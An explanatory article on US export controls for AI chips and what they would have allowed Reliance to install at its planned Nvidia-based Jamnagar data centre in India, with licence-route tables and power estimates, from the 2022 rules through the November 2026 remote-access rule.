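# US AI chip export controls and Reliance's plans for Nvidia computing in India

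## Reliance's Nvidia plans and India's access to American chips before January 2025

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls began in October 2022 as a measure against China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India among the countries facing limits. The largest Indian project planned at the time was a data centre in the state of Gujarat, which Reliance Industries intended to equip with chips from the American company Nvidia.

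### Reliance, Jio and Jamnagar

Reliance is India's largest conglomerate, and its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, is Asia's richest man. The company chose Jamnagar, in western Gujarat, for its AI data centres. It already runs one of the world's largest oil refineries there, as Data Center Knowledge noted in *India's Reliance Is Building Massive 3GW Data Center*. Reliance runs its digital business through a subsidiary, Jio Platforms, which owns the mobile operator Reliance Jio Infocomm. Jio had about 450 million customers in 2023.

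Jio grew by selling mobile data very cheaply. In an October 2024 conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, Ambani said Jio charged 15 cents a gigabyte, against a world average of about $3.50. He wanted to do the same with AI, so that customers could use it without buying a new phone or computer. The computing would therefore have to happen in data centres.

### Chips and megawatts

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them for 2D and 3D graphics, but they turned out to suit any work that splits into many simultaneous calculations, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts. Training and running AI models is such work. The relevant Nvidia chips in this period belong to two generations, Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, released in 2022, and the H200, which has more and faster memory.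 The GB200, which Reliance wanted, joins Blackwell GPUs to one of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors.

Operators state the size of a data centre in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) because power is usually the hardest thing to add to a site later, and the supply remains when the owner replaces old chips. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, and Lockwood gives a maximum of 1,200 watts for the Blackwell B200. A hundred thousand H100s would therefore need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. A site's stated capacity does not determine its number of chips, which also depends on the model, the overhead, and how much of the planned capacity the owner builds and fills.

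### The Nvidia partnership, 2023 to 2024

Nvidia and Reliance first announced their collaboration on 8 September 2023. In its release, NVIDIA (2023) promised access to the GH200, a Hopper-generation product, and to DGX Cloud, its rented supercomputing service. The two companies would build infrastructure more than ten times as powerful as India's fastest supercomputer at the time and develop a large language model trained on the country's languages. The data centres would "eventually expand to 2,000 MW". The release gave no date for the expansion and did not mention Jamnagar.

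In a separate release the same day, Jio Platforms (2023) said Nvidia would provide processors, networking and software for building AI models, while Jio would run the resulting cloud service and deal with its customers. Researchers, start-ups and companies across India were to have access.

Thirteen months later, on 24 October 2024, Ambani joined Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage at the company's AI summit in Mumbai. Huang announced that the two companies were "partnering to build AI infrastructure here in India". Ambani replied that he had been waiting for the GB200 to mature, and that Reliance was building for one gigawatt at Jamnagar, "expandable to multiple gigawatts at one location". He added that Reliance already had its own green power and would not depend on anyone else for electricity.

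Press reports that day were more definite about the hardware. According to *Nvidia to supply AI chips to Reliance partner with Infosys TCS* (2024), a wire story in The Week, Nvidia would supply Blackwell processors to the one-gigawatt site, then under construction, and Hopper chips to other Indian operators such as Yotta Data Services. Rai (2024), in *Nvidia's Huang teams with Asia's richest man on Blackwell AI hub*, expected the site to be among the first in the world to use Blackwell.

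Huang also made a political argument for the project, telling the audience that India "should not export data to import intelligence". Caulfield made that line central to Nvidia's own account, *'India Should Manufacture Its Own AI,' Declares NVIDIA CEO*. A chip supplier has an obvious interest in persuading governments that each country needs its own AI infrastructure. Huang acknowledged in Mumbai that India was still a small part of Nvidia's revenue.

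At the summit, Huang spoke of orders for "tens of thousands" of H100s, but Data Center Dynamics reported that these came from Tata and Yotta, not Reliance. Neither the 2023 releases nor the Mumbai conversation included a number of chips, a price or a delivery date for Reliance.

This leaves the contractual position unclear. Rai described the 2023 arrangements between Nvidia and the Indian conglomerates as "initial pacts". Two years after the summit, Business Standard wrote in *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) that Nvidia had "agreed to supply" the Jamnagar site, which is stronger wording but also gives no terms. The safest reading is that the partnership, the chip generation and the one-gigawatt site were publicly announced commitments by the end of 2024. The two companies had not disclosed how much of this Reliance had bound itself to buy.

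### The three-gigawatt reports of January 2025

A much larger figure appeared on 24 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Ambani is Building World's Biggest Data Center* (2025) reported that Reliance was buying Nvidia chips and setting up a data centre at Jamnagar with an expected total capacity of three gigawatts. Its sources asked not to be named because the details were not public.

Other outlets repeated the figure. TechRadar pointed out that India's entire data centre capacity was then under one gigawatt, and that the planned site would be five times the size of Microsoft's 600-megawatt complex at Boydton, Virginia. Capacity Media's *Ambani's Reliance plan $30bn largest data centre in the world* reported an estimate that the site would cost $20 billion to $30 billion. It also reported that Reliance meant to run the site entirely on green energy, from solar, wind and hydrogen projects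 that it was still developing nearby. In October, however, Ambani had said that the green power was already there.

Data Center Dynamics was more careful than Bloomberg about the chips, writing only that Reliance was "expected to buy" them. None of these reports gave a quantity. The later stories relied on Bloomberg's, so the wide coverage adds little to the evidence. Three gigawatts fits Ambani's remark about expanding to multiple gigawatts, but in January 2025 it was a reported ambition, whereas he had publicly announced the one-gigawatt site.

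Even the smaller plan was large by Indian standards. Hsiao (2025) reported in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties* that industry sources put India's total computing power at the equivalent of about 25,000 advanced GPUs. Reliance hoped to have its GB200 data centre within 24 months.

### What the United States controlled after October 2022

BIS released the first American controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to exports to China, and BIS later added Macau. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation, including its use of AI models in weapons design and surveillance. The 2022 rule identified restricted chips by both their computing performance and their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips.

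A year later BIS concluded that this test let too much through, because chips outside it could train AI models nearly as well as chips inside it. The new rule, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explained to its clients. The replacement test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, which carries the code 3A090.a, if it meets either of two conditions:

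- its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more.

Without the density condition, a buyer could have assembled many small chips, each below 4,800, into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. BIS also created a class, 3A090.b, for somewhat weaker data centre chips. Exporters could ship these under a licence exception, but had to notify BIS in advance if the destination was Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

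### Working out the H100's performance

The formula for TPP is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS, which gives the speed printed on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but with less precision, and multiplying by bit length puts the two speeds on a common scale. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches exactly 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

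Two further instructions affect the result. The speed must be the one for dense matrices, without the gain from "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. And where different number formats produce different results, the highest one counts. Most of the H100 speeds that Nvidia advertises assume sparsity, and the true dense values are half as large, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes. For the more powerful version of the chip, known as the SXM, the sum looks like this:

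| Number format | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | Bit length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP64 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, or 3.3 times the main threshold. Its FP64 figure alone, which matters more for scientific computing than for AI, would put it below 4,800, so it matters that the rule uses the highest result. The Reuters article *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives 15,840 for the H200, which contains the same processor; the difference is due to rounding.

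The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says that Hopper chips exceed the control threshold almost tenfold. That ratio matches the lower threshold of 1,600, which applies only to chips that also meet a performance density threshold. The H100 was controlled under either threshold, but whether a buyer needed a licence for it depended mainly on geography.

### Which countries needed a licence, and where India stood

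US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group D lists countries of concern, with subgroups for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Countries in groups A:5 and A:6 get easier terms. From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send an H100 to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6. The same requirement applied to servers and other computers containing such chips.

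The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls beyond China because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It reviewed applications with a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China, and a presumption of approval for most buyers in the other countries covered.

BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5 in August 2018, citing India's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States (Federal Register, 2018). By then, India had joined three of the four international export control arrangements, all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The move was not about AI chips, but it meant that India was already on the A:5 list when BIS later used that list to exempt countries from its chip controls.

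A law firm's January 2025 analysis on the Trade Compliance Resource Hub confirms this result. It lists all 47 destinations in the three D groups that lack an A:5 or A:6 exemption. The list includes Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not India. The chips were also subject to a separate anti-terrorism control, but the 2018 country chart has no mark for India in the anti-terrorism column.

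Before the AI Diffusion Rule, an ordinary Indian company did not need an American licence to buy an H100, and no US rule capped how many it could buy. The same was true of Blackwell chips, because they belonged to the same control class and their extra performance did not change the list of countries where buyers needed a licence. A company in India did need a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another D:5 country, and BIS separately restricted military uses and organisations it had blacklisted. Nothing in the public accounts of the Jamnagar project suggests that any of these restrictions applied to Reliance, an Indian company with an Indian parent.

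When Ambani and Huang appeared together in Mumbai, supply was a more immediate constraint on Reliance than US export controls. Two months earlier, Nvidia had acknowledged that Blackwell was harder to manufacture than expected. The legal position changed on 13 January 2025, when BIS released a rule requiring a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination, with exemptions for a short list of allies that did not include India.

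## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed at Jamnagar

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The rule took legal effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set a later deadline of 15 January 2026 for three data centre security conditions. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before the first deadline, so companies never had to comply with it.

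The rule had two main aims. The first was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The second, as National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan put it in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries, while letting American AI spread elsewhere. The second aim explains why BIS limited chip quantities even for buyers it had no reason to suspect of smuggling. It also matters more for Jamnagar, because Reliance was planning a site as large as those frontier developers use.

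### India's place among three groups of countries

The rule divided countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, whose companies could buy unlimited numbers of chips for use in those countries. The third was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would presumptively refuse licences. All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

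India's place on the A:5 list had exempted it from the 2023 controls but no longer made a difference for the most powerful class of chips. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the middle-tier countries had in common that the US government believed they had not yet adopted export controls on AI chips comparable to its own. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed instead to India's history of nonalignment, despite its growing strategic ties with the United States.

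The limits did not cover weaker chips. *Silent Saboteurs* (Rhodium Group, 2025) notes, for example, that Nvidia's H20 fell below the control threshold and did not count against any country's allocation. But every Blackwell chip would have needed some form of authorisation to reach Jamnagar, and the forms available depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

### The routes into India

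BIS set its limits in TPP. The H100 figures below are those limits divided by the H100's TPP of about 15,832. The limits come from the text of the rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s | Open to Reliance? | Counted against India's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per company per year | 1,700 | Yes | No |
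| Licences within the country allocation | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Yes | Yes |
| Allocation enlarged by a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025 to 2027 | 99,800 | Yes, if India signed | Yes |
| National validated end user | Per company: 1.58 billion by end-2025, 4.27 billion by end-2026, 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000; 269,900; 319,900 | Yes, if approved | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own total in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company | No | No |

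**Small orders** needed no licence, but the buyer signed a declaration and the seller sent it to BIS. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Each ultimate parent company had one allowance, so Reliance and Jio would have had to share theirs.

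**The country allocation** applied to companies that needed a licence for a larger order. BIS would have approved applications by default until the chips licensed for India since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and then refused the rest. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licences would generally have lasted one year. The allocation did not renew annually, so if Indian buyers had used all of it in 2025, BIS would have licensed no more until 2028 unless it changed the limit. Reliance would have competed for the allocation with other Indian operators, such as Tata and Yotta.

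An agreement between India and the United States could have doubled India's allocation to 1.58 billion TPP (total processing performance), according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. India would have had to give the United States assurances about export controls, technology security and clean energy. No country had given such assurances when BIS published the rule.

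**National validated end user status** was the route that mattered most for Reliance. It gave an approved company its own limit for data centres in one country, in addition to that country's allocation. The limit started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose each quarter until the start of 2027. Gibson Dunn reported that BIS set these limits to keep such companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. A company at the 2027 limit could still have owned three times the computing power of Colossus, the 100,000-H100 supercomputer of Elon Musk's xAI.

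It is unclear whether Reliance could have obtained this status without an agreement between the two governments. BIS wrote in one passage of the rule that such assurances "may be sought" before it approved a company, but in another it made a government agreement a condition of eligibility. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (Sahu and Rao, 2025), an analysis for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, judged approval implausible without an agreement. That seems the safer assumption for a company seeking hundreds of thousands of chips.

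**Universal validated end user status** was open only to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies. Reliance therefore could not have applied, but an American cloud company could have used it at Jamnagar.

### Was India limited to 50,000 chips?

Indian coverage often reduced these routes to a single number. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) summarised a Financial Express explainer that treated 50,000 GPUs as India's procurement cap until 2027. *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* (Outlook Business) and *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* (India Business & Trade) gave the limit as 50,000 a year.

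Neither version is correct. The allocation was a total for three years, and it applied only to chips sold under individual licences. The White House noted that small orders did not count towards it, and BIS confirmed in its FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that purchases by validated end users did not either. The 50,000 figure was measured in H100s, so the number of chips allowed would have been different for other models.

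Under the rule, each approved company could have owned the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in India. Three such companies could together have owned the equivalent of 960,000, and BIS set no limit on how many companies it could approve. Some writers mistook the limit for a single company for a limit on the whole country. Hsiao wrote that middle-tier countries could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs. Business Standard applied one limit to all of India's large data centre operators combined, of 100,000 chips a year, rising to 320,000 in 2027.

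### Conditions for a national authorisation

A company had to meet 19 sets of requirements to become a validated end user. Its data centres had to follow security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the standard the US government uses for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

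The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers, disclose Chinese investors above a small threshold, and report joint ventures with Chinese companies. It had to screen staff who could enter the data centre unescorted. Holders of national status had to give BIS lists of their customers and show that they could verify that the chips were still in India, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. BIS could inspect records on site and revoke the authorisation.

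Harithas thought such conditions would put companies in the middle tier at a disadvantage, because large American cloud companies already had most of the necessary systems. Sahu and Rao worried mainly about smaller Indian operators. Reliance had more money than most for compliance, but it would still have had to open its supply chain and customer list to a foreign regulator.

The conditions also barred a validated end user from using its chips to train a closed model above BIS's threshold, initially 10^26 computing operations, in a middle-tier country without separate permission. An Indian company could not normally have run such a model in its own data centre either, because BIS would normally have refused to let it receive the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Smaller closed models and models of any size with published weights were exempt. Reliance could therefore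 have used exempt models to offer cheap AI to Jio's customers, but it would have needed special permission to train or host a closed frontier model at Jamnagar.

### How much of one gigawatt could Reliance have filled?

The calculation starts with the TPP of a Blackwell chip. Harithas converted the 2027 national limit into 140,666 B200s or 84,400 GB300s, which implies a TPP of 36,000 for each B200 and 60,000 for each GB300. The TPP of the GB200, the version Reliance had named, lies between the two. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated that a cluster of about 20,000 GB200s would use up a country's whole allocation. That implies a TPP of about 40,000 each, counting every GPU separately.

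The second step is to estimate how much electricity each chip accounts for. Lockwood's maximum for the B200, cited earlier, is 1,200 watts. At that wattage, one gigawatt would run 833,000 chips only if nothing else used power. Reliance has not published a breakdown of electricity use for Jamnagar, so this estimate assumes that the chips take between half and three-quarters of the site's electricity, and that other server parts, the network and cooling take the rest. Each B200 then accounts for 1,600 to 2,400 watts, and **one gigawatt would run roughly 420,000 to 625,000 of them**.

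The table below applies the same assumption to the limits.

| Limit | B200s | GB300s | Site power needed for the B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's allocation, if Reliance used all of it | 21,900 | 13,200 | 35–53 MW |
| The same allocation, doubled by agreement | 43,900 | 26,300 | 70–105 MW |
| National status, end of 2025 | 44,000 | 26,400 | 70–106 MW |
| National status, end of 2026 | 118,700 | 71,200 | 190–285 MW |
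| National status, 2027 | 140,700 | 84,400 | 225–338 MW |

With national status, Reliance could have filled between 23% and 34% of a one-gigawatt site with chips in 2027. Without it, India's entire allocation would have filled only about 4% or 5% of the site. At the three gigawatts Bloomberg reported, the limit under national status would have covered about a tenth of the campus.

The power estimate is rough, but the main result does not depend on it. For 140,700 B200s to use a full gigawatt, each would have to account for about 7,100 watts, nearly six times the chip's own maximum. Even if BIS had let Reliance add all of a doubled Indian allocation to its national limit, the chips would have needed only about 295 to 443 megawatts.

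A GB300 has 1.67 times the TPP of a B200, so the limit would have allowed fewer of them. Unless each one also used 1.67 times the power, they would have filled an even smaller part of the site. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that an executive at an American semiconductor company made a similar point at a meeting in Delhi in April 2025. The executive estimated that India's allocation came to only about 17,000 next-generation chips, which is within the range in the table.

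These figures are for a finished site. A first phase of 100 megawatts would have fitted within the national limit from about the end of 2025, and Reliance would have reached that limit only if it had built quickly. Getting approval would have been a more immediate problem. While it waited, Reliance could have used only its small-order allowance of about 750 B200s a year and whatever share of the country allocation it could win.

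### An American tenant at the same site

BIS applied its limits to the owner of the chips, regardless of who owned the building. Reliance could therefore have leased part of the campus to an American cloud company such as Microsoft or Google. The tenant's chips would not have counted against India's allocation or Reliance's limit.

The procedure would also have been easier for the tenant than for Reliance. BIS intended to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate, and one approval would have covered data centres in every country outside the arms-embargoed group. The tenant would then have had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to Jamnagar. Reliance would have needed an authorisation specific to India, possibly with extra conditions, and probably the agreement between governments as well.

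Universal status came with limits on where a company could install its controlled computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and the 18 allies together, with no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. The White House expected 7% to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. For example, a company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could have had up to 140,000 of them in India.

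Patel and colleagues argued that BIS had designed the rule to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign competitors. The advantage is less clear on numbers alone, because a company would have needed the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s worldwide before its 7% limit exceeded the 320,000 open to Reliance in 2027. The executive whom Chaudhuri and Mohanty quoted feared that the 7% limit would hold back American companies with a large presence in India. Patel and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of these companies, because so much of their capacity was in the United States, but they considered Oracle well over the limits.

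The American companies' advantage was more in certainty and room to grow. Their allowance in India would have increased with their fleets of chips, whereas BIS had not set national limits for the years after 2027. Several of them could have leased space at Jamnagar at once, each with its own 7% allowance. Unlike Reliance, they could have stored the weights of the most advanced closed models there without special permission, if the facility met the security standards.

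Leasing could have filled far more of the campus than Reliance's own purchases, but it would have narrowed Reliance's role. A company that operated chips for an owner with universal status needed that status too. Reliance could therefore have supplied the building and electricity, but Jio could not have run the tenant's chips.

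## Indian reactions, the rule's withdrawal and the rules that followed

On 16 January 2025, three days after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, a senior Indian official said the government was still evaluating the rule's effects, according to Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025). The commerce and electronics ministries were studying what it would mean for India's AI programme, including the IndiaAI Mission, a public scheme worth ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion). The scheme was unlikely to be affected much, because it aimed to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, which Sahu and Rao considered far below the rule's limits. Private companies planning much larger data centres were more exposed.

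### Industry and policy researchers in India

Several outlets quoted Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, who expected little effect in the short term. CIO Insider reported his concern that data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs might be "delayed or scaled-down". Jamnagar was a project of that size, and even national validated end user status would have covered at most about a third of a one-gigawatt site. Chandak thought India might obtain that status because it neither produces advanced computing chips nor re-exports them. In a statement carried by Republic World (2025), he also noted that the 120 days before compliance was required gave the incoming Trump administration time to amend the rule.

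Some of Chandak's other comments were less accurate. In India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*, he gave 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000 chips as the limits for India, but these limits applied to each approved company. He also feared for start-ups and universities, though most of them could have used the exemption for small orders.

Reliance had more at stake than almost any other Indian company, but it appears to have made no public comment on the rule. Bloomberg reported its plans for a three-gigawatt campus 11 days after the rule came out, so the plans people were describing had not yet shrunk.

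Sahu and Rao, researchers at the Takshashila Institution, were calmer than Chandak. They argued that 50,000 chips was not an absolute limit. They advised the Indian government to treat national validated end user status as the main route for strategic projects, negotiate the necessary assurances with Washington, and help Indian companies pay for compliance. They also warned that the United States might tighten the limits if Indian companies re-exported chips to Russia.

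Their colleague Pranay Kotasthane thought the rule did "not seem to be a big deal", according to WebJosh's *What is U.S.'s new rule for exporting AI chips?*. He thought it mattered more that Washington had left India out of its group of trusted allies, probably because of chips leaking to Russia.

A Business Standard column went further and argued that most Indian companies would hardly notice. They could rent computing power abroad, import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, or run finished models on cheaper chips such as the H20. The restrictions mainly affected data centres for training AI models, and few Indian companies were training them. The argument is good for companies that use AI but weaker for Reliance, which planned to own the data centre and rent it out.

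### The TRUST initiative

Meanwhile, on 13 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Donald Trump launched the TRUST initiative (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) at the White House. They promised a joint roadmap for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India, a commitment that was hard to reconcile with the rule. The roadmap would also cover removing obstacles to financing, powering and connecting that infrastructure.

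On 10 April, the think tank Carnegie India brought together officials from both countries, companies, lawyers and researchers to discuss the roadmap. Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres there, and so work against the initiative. Participants generally agreed with the rule's aims of preventing smuggling and stopping companies from moving AI training to adversarial countries, but they wanted limits that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. Limits based on either population or AI use would have favoured India much more than a flat allocation that gave it the same number of chips as far smaller countries.

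The meeting also identified obstacles unrelated to export controls, including unreliable power distribution, slow approvals, taxation and the difficulty of financing expensive GPUs.

### American arguments for and against the rule

The Biden administration defended the rule as a way to share AI while keeping control of it. According to Outlook Business, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that managing national security risks "requires trade-offs" and that the rule gave allies access while protecting American interests. Jake Sullivan warned that China, rather than the United States, could determine the future of AI.

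An Indian company that satisfied every concern about diversion to China could still have reached its limit, because the limits also served to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries.

Nvidia objected to the whole approach. In a statement the day BIS released the rule, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, argued that it would control technology already common in gaming computers and weaken America's competitive position. He also complained that the administration had drafted it in secret and without proper congressional review. Nvidia's opposition is unsurprising, since it stood to lose sales in more than a hundred countries. But its point about competition was still relevant to the rule's purpose, because buyers who could not get American chips would have had a reason to look for Chinese ones.

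### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". This last criticism was similar to Kotasthane's complaint about India's place in the rule.

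Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The Commerce Department promised to issue a regulation completing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day:

- one warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, naming Huawei's Ascend series;
- another warned of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models; and
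- a third described how companies could protect their supply chains against diversion.

The first of these discouraged Indian companies from turning to Huawei instead of Nvidia. The second mattered most to data centre operators. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS emphasised that an exporter who knew what kind of AI training its chips would support could need a licence, or face penalties, under existing "catch-all" controls.

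The Indian trade press welcomed the decision, and India Business & Trade said it eased the pressure on Indian cloud companies. Operators such as Tata and Yotta no longer had to plan for sharing one national allocation with Reliance. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told its clients that the rules from before January 2025 remained in effect. It was unclear whether BIS would add new licence requirements later.

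### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce did not publish the promised regulation for a year and a half. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished.

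In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026, GAO considered the two parts of the announcement separately. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, and it knew of no formal steps Commerce had taken to carry it out. But the order not to enforce the rule was final and changed what companies had to do in practice, and GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

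The decision showed how weak the legal basis for India's access had become, although it did not bring the chip limits back. The written rules still required a licence to send a Blackwell chip to Jamnagar, and exporters were relying on an instruction that a later official could have reversed.

On 31 May 2026, BIS also had to clarify that exporters still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Crowell & Moring (2026) explained that this requirement dated from November 2023, so the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had not suspended it.

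### Trade commitments and Pax Silica

American policy towards India became more welcoming during the same period. In a February 2026 joint statement on an interim trade agreement, the two governments pledged to significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other goods for data centres. Later that month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI.

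Neither step guaranteed India a set number of chips or a permanent exemption from licensing. The Commerce Department was still considering worldwide controls in early 2026. Reuters reported in March that the department had withdrawn a draft rule on AI chip exports after sending it to other departments for review. That left India with political support for buying American chips but no new legal protection.

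In January 2025, India's tradition of nonalignment was one explanation for its place in the middle tier. By October, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* described India as central to US AI export strategy despite that tradition.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the next major rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. (The Trump administration now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in regulations.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

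The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, linked the rule to reports that the department had ignored Nvidia chip smuggling to China. Trump was also about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The previous week, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips.

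The rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the limits on India. It also ended the control on the weights of advanced closed models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Reliance therefore no longer faces the restriction that would have kept such models out of its own data centres.

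BIS kept the provision that gives it worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The United States can therefore still decide whether Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, may go to India.

### Five countries, not including India

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that companies there would divert chips. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. The rule also restored the older licence requirements for countries of concern. India was already exempt from those requirements.

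An ordinary Indian company can therefore buy Blackwell chips without a licence, and no American rule limits the number. Reliance was in essentially the same position when it announced its plans in 2024.

The Commerce Secretary can end a country's exemption by adding it to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status for countries that tolerate evasion. Kotasthane's remark about Russia matters more under this system than under the old one, because whether a country is listed depends on the risk of diversion.

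### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

The other main control applies everywhere, including India. Before November 2026, US rules generally did not stop a foreign data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company. BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

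Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

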